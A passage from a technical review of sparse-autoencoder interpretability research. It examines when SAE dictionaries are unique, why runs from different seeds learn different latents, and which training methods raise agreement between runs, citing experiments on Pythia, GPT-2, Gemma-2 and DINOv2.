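The theorem proves that such dictionaries exist, but not that training produces them. The paper's abstract nevertheless presents the theory as showing that different runs are likely to give different dictionaries and codes. The constructed dictionary is an extreme case, in which all the decoder vectors lie in a single $k$-dimensional subspace.

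### Restricted isometry and small errors

The spark condition excludes exact dependence between decoder vectors, but near-dependence also causes trouble when the reconstruction is imperfect. The restricted isometry property limits how close to dependent any small set of decoder vectors can be. For some $\delta$ below 1 and every $2k$-sparse $z$, it requires

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2.$$

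Suppose two $k$-sparse codes $z$ and $z'$ both reconstruct an input to within $\varepsilon$. Their reconstructions are then at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, and the left-hand inequality gives

$$\|z - z'\| \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{\sqrt{1-\delta}}.$$

The codes differ by at most $2.8\varepsilon$ when $\delta = 0.5$, but they can differ by $20\varepsilon$ when $\delta = 0.99$, so in that case they can be very different even if the reconstruction error is small.

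There are far too many sets of $2k$ latents to check them all. Nelson and colleagues use a relaxed version that applies only to sets which the data produce: take two random inputs, pool the latents active on either, and require the inequality for that pool. A result based on the relaxed version holds only for the kind of data used to check it. They prove that two SAEs have nearly the same dictionary and codes if both meet these conditions:

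- The relaxed property holds for some $\delta$ below 1.
- For every latent, there are two inputs whose active latents have only that one in common, and no two latents always fire together.
- On inputs that activate the same $k$ latents, the activations vary in all $k$ dimensions.
- The inputs have bounded length, and the reconstruction error on every input is at most a small $\varepsilon$.

Like Hillar and Sommer's, the proof first matches subspaces and then finds single latents where they intersect. The differences between the two dictionaries and between the two sets of codes shrink to zero as $\varepsilon$ does. After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues began translating the proofs into Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. They found that their original assumption about varied activations was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one. The computer-checked version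 covers most of the argument but takes the consequences of the stronger assumption as given.

The limit on $\varepsilon$ is very strict. It is

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{\zeta(1-\delta)\,\alpha}{8\sqrt{k}\,(\alpha+2)}, \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{1-\Big(\frac{2\delta}{1+\delta}\Big)^2},$$

where $\zeta$ measures how varied the activations are. For inputs of length one, $\zeta$ can be at most about $1/\sqrt{1-\delta}$, because it can't exceed the length of a code. Even in the best case, with $\delta = 0$, the limit is then about $1/(24\sqrt{k})$, or 0.0066 for $k = 40$. Nelson and colleagues' own SAEs on Pythia-160M have mean squared errors between 0.148 and 0.179 on inputs of length one, so their typical error is about 0.4, some 60 times too large. The theorem therefore identifies properties that ought to help, without guaranteeing anything about SAEs trained on a language model.

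### Three obstacles and a modified SAE

Nelson and colleagues name three properties of ordinary SAEs that stand in the way of identifiability:

- **Opposed pairs.** Because TopK latents can't subtract their decoder vectors, dictionaries often contain two latents that point in nearly opposite directions. Such a pair is almost dependent. If it is exactly opposed, the restricted isometry property fails for any pool that contains both.
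- **Poor conditioning.** Latents that are active on the same or different inputs may have decoder vectors too close to dependent for the codes to be unique.
- **Weak encoders.** One matrix multiplication followed by a cutoff can't compute the best sparse code in general, as the failure of the round-trip property also shows.

Opposed pairs are an obstacle to the theory more than to repeatability itself, since two runs could learn the same pairs.

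Nelson and colleagues change one thing for each obstacle. They replace TopK with AbsTopK, which keeps the $k$ activations largest in absolute value, with their signs, so that one latent can cover both directions. To improve conditioning, they add a penalty to the loss. For a set $S$ of latents, the penalty is

$$R_S = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\,\sum_{j \in S,\, j \ne i} \cos^2(d_i, d_j),$$

the sum of a latent's squared cosines with the others in the set, averaged over the set. They compute it on the $2k$ latents that respond most strongly to each input. AbsTopK with this penalty is the identifiable SAE, or iSAE. A further version, iSAE-ME, has an encoder that revises its code over five steps, so that it can correct for overlap between active latents.

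They tested the changes on two synthetic datasets and on activations from Pythia-160M and the vision encoder DINOv2. All the vectors have 768 dimensions, and all the SAEs have 4,096 latents with $k = 40$. Each synthetic dataset has 4,096 true directions, scattered uniformly in one and clustered in the other. The dictionary score is PW-MCC. For the code score, they matched latents between runs, then divided the number active on an input in both runs by the number active in either.

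| Data and score | TopK | AbsTopK | iSAE | iSAE-ME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, scattered: dictionary | 0.606 | 0.935 | 0.933 | 0.999 |
| Synthetic, scattered: code | 0.113 | 0.487 | 0.487 | 0.997 |
| Synthetic, clustered: dictionary | 0.633 | 0.804 | 0.843 | 0.932 |
| Synthetic, clustered: code | 0.149 | 0.393 | 0.497 | 0.873 |
| Pythia-160M: dictionary | 0.813 | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.797 |
| Pythia-160M: code | 0.398 | 0.631 | 0.526 | 0.375 |
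| DINOv2: dictionary | 0.836 | 0.862 | 0.846 | 0.807 |
| DINOv2: code | 0.519 | 0.524 | 0.585 | 0.356 |

Two runs can have a high dictionary score and still activate many different latents on the same token. The TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M have a dictionary score of 0.813, close to the 0.818 that Song and colleagues found on the same model at another layer and width. But their code score is 0.398, which means that two runs share only about 23 of their 40 active latents on a typical token. With AbsTopK, they share about 31.

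On synthetic data, the results fit the theory well. An ordinary encoder leaves a squared error of 0.318 on the scattered directions, even though the data contain no noise and the AbsTopK dictionaries are nearly correct. The five-step encoder reduces the error to 0.001, and the runs become almost identical. That error is still above the theorem's limit, so the dictionary can be nearly unique well outside the conditions of the proof. The comparison with TopK is less informative because the synthetic codes include negative coefficients, which a TopK SAE can't represent with one latent per direction.

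Results on real activations are mixed. On Pythia-160M, AbsTopK improves both scores, but adding the conditioning penalty lowers both, even though it reduces $R_S$ as intended, from 0.183 to 0.114. That is close to the 0.103 expected for 80 random directions in 768 dimensions. On DINOv2, the penalty lowers the dictionary score and raises the code score. A low $R_S$ doesn't show that the relaxed property holds, because $R_S$ is an average and $\delta$ depends on the worst case.

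Nelson and colleagues also computed codes with orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard algorithm that builds a sparse code one latent at a time, to separate the dictionary's effect from the encoder's. On Pythia-160M, the penalty raised the agreement between these codes from 0.398 to 0.472. Better conditioning thus made the codes easier to determine from the dictionary, but it did not help the SAE's own encoder.

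The five-step encoder gave the lowest reconstruction error on both real models but also the lowest agreement between runs, below even TopK. If reconstruction error were the main obstacle to agreement, one would expect this encoder's runs to agree the most. The modified SAEs were also not clearly more useful. On Pythia-160M, all four types scored between 0.906 and 0.909 at detecting known concepts, and TopK was best at removing spurious correlations from a classifier.

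### Equally good solutions and local optima

Two runs can disagree because several dictionaries achieve the same lowest loss and each run finds a different one. Even if only one dictionary is best, they can disagree because at least one run gets stuck at a local optimum, where no small change to the weights reduces the loss. Uniqueness theorems can rule out only the first cause. They start from two solutions that already fit the data, so they do not establish whether training will find one.

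Song and colleagues attribute the disagreement between their overly wide SAEs to equally good solutions. Nelson and colleagues attribute the poor agreement of iSAE-ME on real activations mainly to optimization, since its encoder can clearly reach a low error. They also mention that 4,096 latents may be too few to represent the activations adequately. The optimization explanation is plausible but untested. A more capable encoder might also let more dictionaries reach the same low error.

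If the final losses of several seeds differ clearly, some of the runs have not reached the best solution. If the losses are equal, the runs could still be at different local optima that are about equally good. One could then reorder the latents of one run to match another and measure the loss while interpolating between the two sets of weights. A flat loss would suggest a continuous family of equally good solutions, while a rise partway would mean that a barrier separates the two solutions, at least on this path.

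The two causes have different remedies. If several dictionaries fit equally well, the starting weights will still determine which one a better optimizer finds, and only a change to the loss, the width, the sparsity or the data can single one out. If runs get stuck, a better starting point or training procedure could be enough. On GPT-2, the share of unstable latents plateaus, which makes slow convergence an unlikely explanation for those latents but is compatible with either cause.

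## Agreement between subspaces when individual latents disagree

Dictionaries from two runs that fit the activations equally well can cover the same region of activation space with different directions, so few of their latents match even though both capture the same content. Gerasimov and colleagues propose that much of the instability they see on GPT-2 is of this kind.

### Two sets of latents for one plane

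Suppose a model represents some property in a plane, so that this part of the activation vector can point in any direction within it. Activations can't be negative, so an SAE needs at least three latents to cover the plane. Run A learns latents at 0°, 120° and 240°, and run B learns latents at 60°, 180° and 300°. Either set can rebuild any vector in the plane from at most two active latents. The vector of length one at 60° takes a single latent in run B and two in run A:

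$$(0.5,\ 0.866) = 1 \times (1,\ 0) + 1 \times (-0.5,\ 0.866).$$

Every latent in run A is 60° from its nearest counterparts in run B. The cosine is 0.5, so none of the latents counts as shared, even though the two runs' latents span the same plane. The subspace of a group of latents is the set of all weighted sums of their decoder vectors, and comparing subspaces can show this agreement.

Such disagreement is limited in a plane when the matching threshold is a cosine of 0.7. Four evenly spaced latents put every direction in the plane within 45° of one of them, a cosine of at least 0.707. So if a run has four or more well-spread latents in a plane, any latent from another run in that plane will have a match. But in a subspace with hundreds of dimensions, even thousands of latents can leave most directions without a close match.

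### How many dimensions the unstable latents occupy

To find out whether unstable latents lie in a smaller region than stable ones, Gerasimov and colleagues put the decoder vectors of each group into a matrix and computed its singular values, $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$. These measure how far the vectors extend along a series of perpendicular axes, starting with the longest. If all the vectors lay in one plane, only two singular values would be above zero. The effective rank turns the list into a number of dimensions:

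$$\text{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

If $r$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is $r$. If the singular values are 3 and 1, it is 1.75 rather than 2, because the vectors extend less along the second axis.

A larger group of latents can have a higher effective rank just because of its size. For each run, Gerasimov and colleagues therefore cut all groups down to the size of the smallest one and averaged over 50 random subsamples. The results are averages over the 96 runs on GPT-2, whose activation vectors have 768 dimensions:

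| Reappearance probability | Effective rank as a share of 768 | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.01 | 0.587 | 451 |
| At most 0.05 | 0.649 | 498 |
| At least 0.95 | 0.808 | 621 |
| At least 0.99 | 0.804 | 617 |

Random directions have a share below 1 because, by chance, they extend further along some axes than others. For 768 random directions in 768 dimensions, the share is about 0.80, and it rises with the number of directions. The stable latents are thus spread over the space roughly as random directions are, while the unstable ones are more concentrated. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the concentration might come from attention layers, whose outputs tend to occupy fewer dimensions than the residual stream has.

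The reduction is moderate, however. A region of 450 to 500 dimensions is still more than half of the space, and has far more dimensions than the plane in the example.

### Whether one run's subspace explains another run's latents

A smaller region could still be a different region in every run. To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues took the $r$ longest axes of the unstable latents in run $a$ and measured how much of the unstable latents in run $s$ lies along them:

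$$\text{EV}^{(a \to s)}(r) = \frac{\|P^{(a)}(r)\,X^{(s)}\|_F^2}{\|X^{(s)}\|_F^2}.$$

Here $X^{(s)}$ holds the decoder vectors from run $s$, $P^{(a)}(r)$ projects them onto the axes from run $a$, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Decoder vectors have length one, so the score is the average share of a decoder vector's squared length that lies in the other run's subspace. They averaged this score over all pairs of runs and compared it with the score for each run's latents on that run's own axes. The two scores were close for both stable and unstable latents.

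If unstable latents pointed in arbitrary directions, the within-run and cross-run scores would differ widely. With two sets of 768 random directions in 768 dimensions, the 384 longest axes of one set would capture about 89% of that set but only 50% of the other. Close agreement between the two scores therefore rules out arbitrary directions.

But random directions are too easy a baseline. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and SAEs train their decoder vectors to reconstruct that variation. Any two groups of latents trained on the same activations would probably overlap more than random directions do, even if they had nothing else in common. For the GPT-2 test, Gerasimov and colleagues compare only against the stable latents. These recur individually across runs, so their subspaces are bound to overlap. This comparison shows how high the overlap can get, but not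 how much to expect without a shared region.

Three further baselines would help:

- The main axes of the activations themselves, to see how much of the unstable latents they explain.
- Unstable latents from one run against stable latents from another.
- Unstable latents from SAEs on the randomly initialized GPT-2, which would show whether the overlap depends on anything the model learned.

The subspaces could also overlap because individual latents partly match across runs. If an unstable latent typically had a counterpart at a cosine similarity of 0.6 in other runs, the subspaces would overlap considerably even without any mixing of several latents. The distribution of unstable latents' highest cosine similarities with latents in other runs would show how common these partial matches are.

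Gerasimov and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize unstable latents from their decoder vectors, which partly makes up for the missing baselines. The classifier works almost as well on other runs as on the one it was trained on, so unstable latents must occupy a region that differs from the other latents' region in a similar way in each run. A tendency of all latents to follow the activations would not produce this difference.

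The classifier is linear, though, so it gives a high score to latents that point to one side of a flat boundary. This does not directly test for a subspace, because a subspace that contains a direction also contains its opposite, and a linear classifier scores the two differently. The classifier's success means that unstable latents tend to point to the same side of the boundary, perhaps because many of them respond to similar spelling patterns.

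### A synthetic model with 20 features in a plane

Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic dataset to check whether a shared low-dimensional region is enough to make latents unstable. Their dictionary has 100 true features in 32 dimensions. The first 80 point in generic directions, and the other 20 lie in one plane. Each data vector is the sum of eight features, each with strength 1. The team trained TopK SAEs with $k = 8$ on this data from several seeds.

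The SAEs recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly, and these features recurred in nearly every run. The latents for the 20 features in the plane matched the true features poorly and had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25. Together, however, those latents spanned similar subspaces in different runs, clearly more similar than random subspaces. The pattern was the same for other choices of $k$ and of the number of shared dimensions.

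The plane violates the spark condition because any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent. Each feature there is a combination of any two others that aren't parallel. When a data vector contains two or more features from the plane, their sum also lies in the plane, and an SAE can reconstruct that sum from two suitably placed latents, whichever features produced it. If all sets of eight features are equally likely, half of the data vectors contain two or more features from the plane.

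Other dictionaries may still fit worse than the true one when the uniqueness conditions fail. In another 34% of the data, exactly one of the eight features comes from the plane. The seven generic features take up seven of the eight places, leaving one latent for the plane. That latent can rebuild the feature exactly only if it points in the same direction, so the true dictionary has a small advantage on these inputs. With 20 evenly spaced latents in the plane, the nearest one would be at most 9° off and would miss at most 2.4% of the feature's squared length.

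A further experiment confirms that the data still contain information about the individual features. Take an input with one feature $g$ from the plane, on which one unstable latent fires and contributes $\hat{g}$ to the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ of the data vector $h$. If the SAE gets the generic features right, subtracting the reconstruction and adding back that latent's contribution leaves the true feature:

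$$h - \hat{h} + \hat{g} \approx g.$$

Gerasimov and colleagues collected such vectors, sorted them into 20 clusters and replaced the unstable decoder vectors with the cluster centres. The new vectors were much closer to the true features, but explained variance didn't improve when they froze these vectors and retrained the encoder. The method requires knowing how many features lie in the plane. It probably also benefits from the constant strength of 1, because features of varying strength would form lines instead of compact clusters.

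Rotation within a plane can't easily explain a figure as low as 0.25. If each run placed 20 latents at random angles in the plane, a given latent would have a counterpart above 0.7 in more than 99% of other runs. If the usual threshold applies here, many of the unstable latents must point partly out of the plane or cluster within it. For example, they might combine a direction in the plane with part of a generic feature.

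This model may also not apply to GPT-2. With $k = 64$, the spark condition fails if some set of 128 decoder vectors is linearly dependent, but vectors that spread over 450 or more dimensions don't have to contain such a set. The mechanism would apply more directly if the region consisted of many small subspaces, such as about 240 separate planes, which would add up to 480 dimensions. One could look for such subspaces by checking whether a few unstable latents from one run can reconstruct an unstable latent from another.

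Gerasimov and colleagues present the low-rank region as one concrete mechanism that can produce unstable latents. They write that their results do not prove that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

### Concepts that lie on curves

One reason a model might use small subspaces is that some concepts vary continuously or in a cycle. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked at the activations of Llama 3.1 8B on sentences that differ in one such concept. The activations for days of the week formed a circle, those for years a helix, and those for colours a bowl-shaped surface. They call these shapes manifolds, meaning curved structures with few dimensions. Moving an activation vector along a manifold smoothly changed the model's predictions, so the manifolds affect what the model does.

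An SAE can represent a manifold in several ways:

- In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the space around the manifold, and the same group fires at every point on it.
- In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch of the manifold and rarely fires together with the others.
- In dilution, many latents with overlapping stretches fire at each point, and no small group accounts for the whole.

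Shattering and dilution are two forms of what Bhalla and colleagues call tiling. They argue that a manifold has many equally valid tilings, and that different starting weights may lead to different ones. Paulo and Belrose had similarly suggested that runs might find different ways to "linearize" features that are not single directions.

Bhalla and colleagues tested how SAEs represent manifolds on synthetic data with 48 known shapes in 128 dimensions, with four shapes present at a time. TopK SAEs came closest to capture at a $k$ of about 4. Smaller values led to shattering and larger ones to dilution. They also trained five types of SAE on Llama, most with 64 to 256 active latents, and found mostly dilution. Rebuilding a manifold took many more latents than the manifold has dimensions. On the manifold for calendar years, some latents fired on years with a particular final digit and others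 on particular decades. If dilution gives runs more ways to divide a manifold, this would help explain why TopK runs agree less at larger $k$.

Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs of different types, rather than different seeds, using optimal transport, a matching method that can spread one latent's match over several others. The decoder vectors aligned only weakly, but the activations aligned strongly when the comparison was restricted to inputs from one manifold. This is what one would expect if the SAEs tile the same shapes differently, but also if they simply reconstruct well, because, as Bhalla and colleagues point out, good reconstruction requires the activations to preserve the geometry.

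Tiling a simple shape is also unlikely to produce unshared latents under the usual rule. Suppose one run learns seven latents evenly spaced around the circle of weekdays and centred on the days, while another run's seven are centred on the midnights between them. The nearest latents from the two runs are then 26° apart, with a cosine of 0.90, so they count as shared even though one fires on Monday and the other on late Monday and early Tuesday. Tiling can explain latents with no counterpart above 0.7 only if the concepts extend over more dimensions or the runs use only two or three latents for a circle.

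Bhalla and colleagues also describe a way to find the latents that belong to one manifold. They record only whether each latent is on or off, then fit a model that estimates how strongly each pair tends to fire together or exclude each other, after accounting for the other latents. On Llama, this separated the latents for temperature, colours and political bias into groups, which cosines between decoder vectors did not do. They consider the method unreliable when latents respond to several concepts. Still, applying it to SAEs trained from two seeds would be a fairly direct test of whether their unshared latents divide up the same concepts.

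### Feature absorption and splitting

Feature absorption, in which a general latent stays off where a more specific one fires, offers a different explanation. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) traced it to features that form a hierarchy. An SAE with separate latents for "starts with S" and "short" has to activate both on the word "short". Adding the "starts with S" direction to the decoder vector of the "short" latent lets the SAE leave the general latent off.

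Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with four perpendicular features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When a specific feature occurred only together with a more general one, the general feature's latent stopped firing whenever both were present, and the specific latent's decoder vector became the sum of both features. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested. They distinguish it from feature splitting, in which a wider SAE replaces a general latent with several specific ones, such as separate latents for words that begin with uppercase "L" and lowercase "l".

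*SAEBench* (2025) describes how a latent for "starts with S" might fire on 95% of the right words and miss an arbitrary 5%. The missed words could easily differ between runs. Feature splitting could also contribute to disagreement between individual latents. EleutherAI's post notes that TopK and JumpReLU SAEs split features more than SAEs with an L1 penalty do.

Paulo and Belrose's objection, that absorption and disagreement change in opposite directions with longer training, also applies to *k*, though not to width:

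| Change | Absorption | Disagreement between TopK runs |
|---|---|---|
| Larger *k* | Falls | Rises |
| Longer training | Rises | Falls |
| Wider dictionary | Rises | Rises |

The entry for *k* agrees with *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), which interprets the SAEBench results as showing high absorption when few latents are active. The trends make it unlikely that absorption causes most of the disagreement, but they don't rule out a smaller contribution that other causes outweigh.

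Absorption may also be too weak to prevent a match. In Chanin and colleagues' example from Gemma-2 2B, the latent for "short" had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction for "starts with S", but it compensated by firing about five times as strongly as the general latent. Removing that component would leave a decoder vector with a cosine of 0.99 to the original, so a run with absorption and one without it would still share the latent. In the toy model, where the absorbed part is as large as the specific feature, the cosine is 0.707, which is just enough for a match. It falls to 0.5 if two runs add different general features to the same specific one.

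Absorption and shared subspaces can both explain the same disagreement, because absorption can change individual latents without changing the subspace they span. If one run has latents for "starts with S" and "short", and another has latents for "starts with S" and the sum of the two, both pairs span the same plane. Measuring the overlap between subspaces therefore can't distinguish absorption from other mixing. The unstable latents on GPT-2 would be a good place to measure absorption directly, because many of them respond to the beginnings of words, and the standard absorption test uses first letters.

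### Why crowded latents recur more often

Lim and colleagues found that latents in crowded parts of the dictionary recur across runs more often than isolated ones, the opposite of what one would expect if unstable latents were interchangeable directions. They prefer the explanation that crowded regions hold important concepts, while isolated latents arise by chance from the starting weights. They compare this explanation, only as an analogy, to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which proposes that neural networks converge on a shared model of reality.

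Lim and colleagues also consider an explanation that builds on the reproducible subspaces of Gerasimov and colleagues. If a crowded region returns in every run, a latent in it will always have a similarity above 0.7 with some direction in another run, even if that direction represents something else. The weekday example would fit this explanation. They reject it because matched latents fire on the same tokens, whereas latents from two offset tilings of the same concept would fire together much less.

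Their test covers only latents that recur in every run, so it doesn't show what the unstable latents are. In GPT-2, at least, accidents of the SAE's starting weights can't fully explain them. If they could, the unstable latents should look like random directions, but their effective rank is too low for that, their subspaces overlap between runs, and a classifier trained on one run can identify them in another.

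Latents can be isolated from one another and still share a subspace if the subspace is large. About 1,300 latents on GPT-2 are unstable. If they pointed in random directions within a 475-dimensional subspace, the average cosine between one of them and its ten nearest neighbours in the group would be about 0.13, no higher than for 16,384 random directions in all 768 dimensions. The crowding result is hard to reconcile only with many interchangeable latents crowding into a plane, and the 0.7 threshold would usually count such latents as shared anyway. Measuring crowding and reappearance on the same GPT-2 runs would show whether the isolated latents are the ones that make up the shared subspace.

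## Training methods that raise agreement between runs

Two runs that start from the same weights and see the same data in the same order end with the same latents. Their agreement is no evidence about the larger model, because the runs could not have differed. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) therefore distinguishes stability, where two runs agree at the end of training, from stabilization, where runs with different starting weights grow more alike as they train. The paper tests for stabilization by tracking the distance between two dictionaries throughout training. For ordinary TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M with 4,096 latents and *k* = 20, the distance started high and fell steadily. After 50 million tokens, the mean maximum cosine similarity was about 0.83.

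A method that raises agreement should pass the same test. Its runs should start far apart and end closer together than ordinary runs do.

### Coupling several SAEs during training

An early method puts agreement directly into the loss. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, train $N$ SAEs in parallel and add a penalty for each pair that differs:

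$$\frac{2\alpha}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\text{MMCS}(W^{(i)}, W^{(j)})\big).$$

The constant $\alpha$ scales the penalty. The method, called mutual feature regularization, also restarts an SAE from new weights if too many of its latents are inactive early in training.

The idea came from synthetic data with 512 true features in 256 dimensions. Latents that matched more closely between two SAEs tended to match a true feature more closely, with a correlation of 0.625. But each SAE had about 15 latents that matched well across runs and resembled no true feature. These latents rarely fired, and restarting the SAEs reduced the number of them to about five.

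On the first MLP of GPT-2, Marks and colleagues coupled five SAEs with *k* between 6 and 30. Coupling lowered reconstruction error by 17.5% at *k* = 6, from 0.00160 to 0.00132 (they give 21% because they divide by the smaller number), but raised it by 8.6% at *k* = 30. These SAEs were trained on only 2 million tokens and were poor with or without the penalty. At *k* = 6, replacing the MLP's output with the reconstruction raised GPT-2's next-token loss from 3.1 to more than 10.

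Marks and colleagues give no agreement score for GPT-2. A score between SAEs trained together would be weak evidence of consistency between runs, because the penalty favors any dictionary they share, even one that fits the model badly. A fair test would be to train two groups separately and compare an SAE from each.

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) describes a method by Martin-Linares and Ling that trains an SAE in repeated cycles. After each cycle, the method selects the latents that contribute most to next-token prediction and freezes their encoder vectors for the next cycle. A core of 197 latents out of 65,000 persisted across cycles, but some of that persistence is automatic because the encoder vectors were frozen.

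### Tying decoder vectors to data points

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, restrict where decoder vectors can point. They first run k-means clustering, which sorts the activation vectors into groups and returns the average of each group, its centroid. Every decoder vector must then be a weighted average of these centroids, plus a small correction:

$$D = WC + \Lambda, \qquad W_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j W_{ij} = 1, \quad \|\Lambda_i\| \le \delta.$$

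The rows of $C$ are the centroids, and the rows of $D$ are the decoder vectors. Training adjusts $W$ and $\Lambda$ but leaves $C$ fixed.

On the vision encoder DINOv2, the average matched cosine over four runs was 0.927 with this constraint and 0.542 for ordinary TopK SAEs. Explained variance was almost the same, at 0.893 with it and 0.895 without it.

However, the published pseudocode starts $W$ as the identity matrix and $\Lambda$ at zero, so each decoder vector begins as one of the centroids. If the runs share their centroids, they start with identical dictionaries, and only their encoders differ. Brzozowski and Chung separated the effect of this start from that of the constraint, using DINOv2 activations on images of rabbits and Pythia-160M activations on text. The table converts their distances to matched cosines:

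| Training method | DINOv2: cosine | DINOv2: explained variance | Pythia-160M: cosine | Pythia-160M: explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.567 | 0.573 | 0.800 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, centroid start | 0.757 | 0.542 | 0.830 | 0.758 |
| TopK, centroid start | 0.932 | 0.570 | 0.888 | 0.914 |

Ordinary TopK SAEs that start from the centroids agree more between runs than archetypal SAEs do, so the archetypal constraint doesn't produce the agreement in these experiments. The TopK SAEs also reconstruct better.

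Brzozowski and Chung also trained archetypal SAEs from random starts on Pythia-160M. The mean maximum cosine rose from about 0.12 to 0.65 over 50 million tokens, but ordinary TopK SAEs reached 0.83. The constraint may not be the only reason for the slower progress, because a random average of thousands of centroids lies close to their overall mean, which is a poor place to start. They tried only one set of training settings, and longer training might change the ranking.

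A second problem is that if the average activation vector is far from zero, all the centroids point in roughly its direction, which raises the cosine between them. Brzozowski and Chung measured an average cosine between centroids of 0.36 on Pythia-160M and 0.30 on DINOv2. Both fell to almost zero once they subtracted the average activation. Fel and colleagues write that they standardized their activations, which would remove the offset, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

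Starting from centroids could still be a legitimate way to raise agreement, because the centroids come from the data. One could test this by computing new centroids for each run from a different sample of activations. If the runs still agreed, the agreement would come from the data rather than from shared starting values.

The constraint may also help single latents detect individual objects. Fel and colleagues tested this on collages of four objects, and accuracy was 94–96% for relaxed archetypal SAEs and 81–83% for TopK. The constraint seems to hurt reconstruction more on language models, as the drop on Pythia-160M suggests. Gerasimov and colleagues also couldn't get competitive reconstruction from archetypal SAEs on text activations.

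### Aligning encoders and ordering latents

In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung point to a method of their own as a better route to agreement. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, require the dot product of each latent's encoder and decoder vectors to equal one. They train a free vector $a_i$ and compute the encoder vector from it:

$$e_i = a_i + \frac{1-a_i^{\top}d_i}{\|d_i\|^2}\,d_i, \qquad \text{so that} \quad e_i^{\top}d_i = 1.$$

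Of the two conditions for the round-trip property, this is the one that a wide dictionary can meet.

For TopK SAEs on Gemma-2 2B with about 65,000 latents and *k* = 20, the mean maximum cosine similarity between runs was higher than with standard training from early in training until the end. Reconstruction also improved. In ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents, the share of dead latents fell from about 20% to nearly zero.

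Brzozowski and Chung argue that agreement rises because the constraint shrinks the set of weights that training can reach. That is a weak explanation, because the constraint removes only one of the 2,304 dimensions in which each encoder vector can vary on Gemma-2, and it still allows every possible dictionary. Fewer dead latents could explain at least part of the gain. Comparing only latents that fire in both kinds of SAE would show how much of the gain remains to be explained.

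Another constraint gives the latents a fixed order. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* builds on the nested dictionaries of Matryoshka SAEs. Its ordered SAE uses nested dropout, which cuts off the list of latents at a random point during training, so the latents before the cut must reconstruct the input as well as possible without the rest.

Giving latents a fixed order can raise a matched score by ruling out mixtures of features. Putting latents in the same positions doesn't raise the score by itself, because matching already corrects for differences in order. For example, suppose three quarters of inputs contain only *cat* and the rest contain only *car*, where the two are perpendicular directions of length one. With *k* = 2, a TopK SAE can reconstruct both perfectly from *cat* and *car*, but also from *car* and *cat − 2 car*. If only the first latent in the list is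 kept, the average squared error is 0.25 for the first dictionary with *cat* first. It is at least 3.25 for the second, because reconstructing *cat* requires adding 2 *car* to *cat − 2 car*, and one of those latents is now missing. Training on both the full list and the shortened one therefore favours *cat* and *car*.

The paper proves that nested dropout recovers ordered features in a special case and reports better consistency on Gemma-2 2B and Pythia-70M. But nesting doesn't always help. In Song and colleagues' comparison, Matryoshka BatchTopK SAEs had lower PW-MCC than ordinary BatchTopK SAEs on both language models.

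### Changing the text or the error measure

Another approach is to change the training data instead of constraining the SAE. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) trains SAEs on text generated by the language model, because web text may contain material unlike anything in the model's training data. It measures the share of latents with a cosine similarity above 0.7 between two seeds, after training on 100 million tokens for most models. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, training on this generated text improves agreement between seeds.

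If generated text is less varied than collected text, this gain might arise only because there are fewer rare patterns to learn, since latents for rare patterns are among the hardest to reproduce. Generated text might also speed up convergence without changing the final level of agreement, because 100 million tokens is early in training compared with Lim and colleagues' SAEs, whose stable share was still rising well after that point.

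Gerasimov and colleagues tried changing the error measure. Ordinary squared error gives most weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot. Since unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction, they may lie in directions that this measure neglects. For the error vector $r = \hat{x} - x$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the activations, the modified loss is

$$r^{\top}(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-\alpha}\,r, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

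At $\alpha = 0$, this loss is ordinary squared error. At $\alpha = 1$, using it is close to training on whitened activations, which vary equally in all directions. For example, if $\lambda$ is negligible and the variance is 100 along one axis and 1 along another, an error of 10 along the first counts as much as an error of 1 along the second.

Raising $\alpha$ could reduce the share of unstable latents, but it substantially lowered explained variance. Some drop is inevitable, because explained variance is computed from ordinary squared error, which training no longer minimizes.

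### L2 weight penalties and the loss of live latents

Jedryszek and Crook penalize large weights, a standard technique for choosing among solutions that fit equally well:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda_w\big(\|W_{\text{enc}}\|_F^2 + \|W_{\text{dec}}\|_F^2\big).$$

Because they also fix the length of every decoder vector at one, the decoder term is constant and the penalty affects only the encoder.

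The experiments used TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on layer 3 of Pythia-70M with three seeds and *k* between 40 and 320. With $\lambda_w = 10^{-4}$, the share of live latents that met Paulo and Belrose's strict rule rose from under 2% to about 35%, and the mean maximum cosine similarity rose from at most 0.32 to about 0.7.

The penalty also left most latents dead. At *k* = 40, only 1,699 stayed live, about 10% of the dictionary. The penalty shrinks every encoder vector at each step, and only latents that fire often get large enough updates from the reconstruction error to offset this shrinkage. As a rarely used latent's encoder vector shrinks, so do its activations, and it ranks among the *k* largest even less often.

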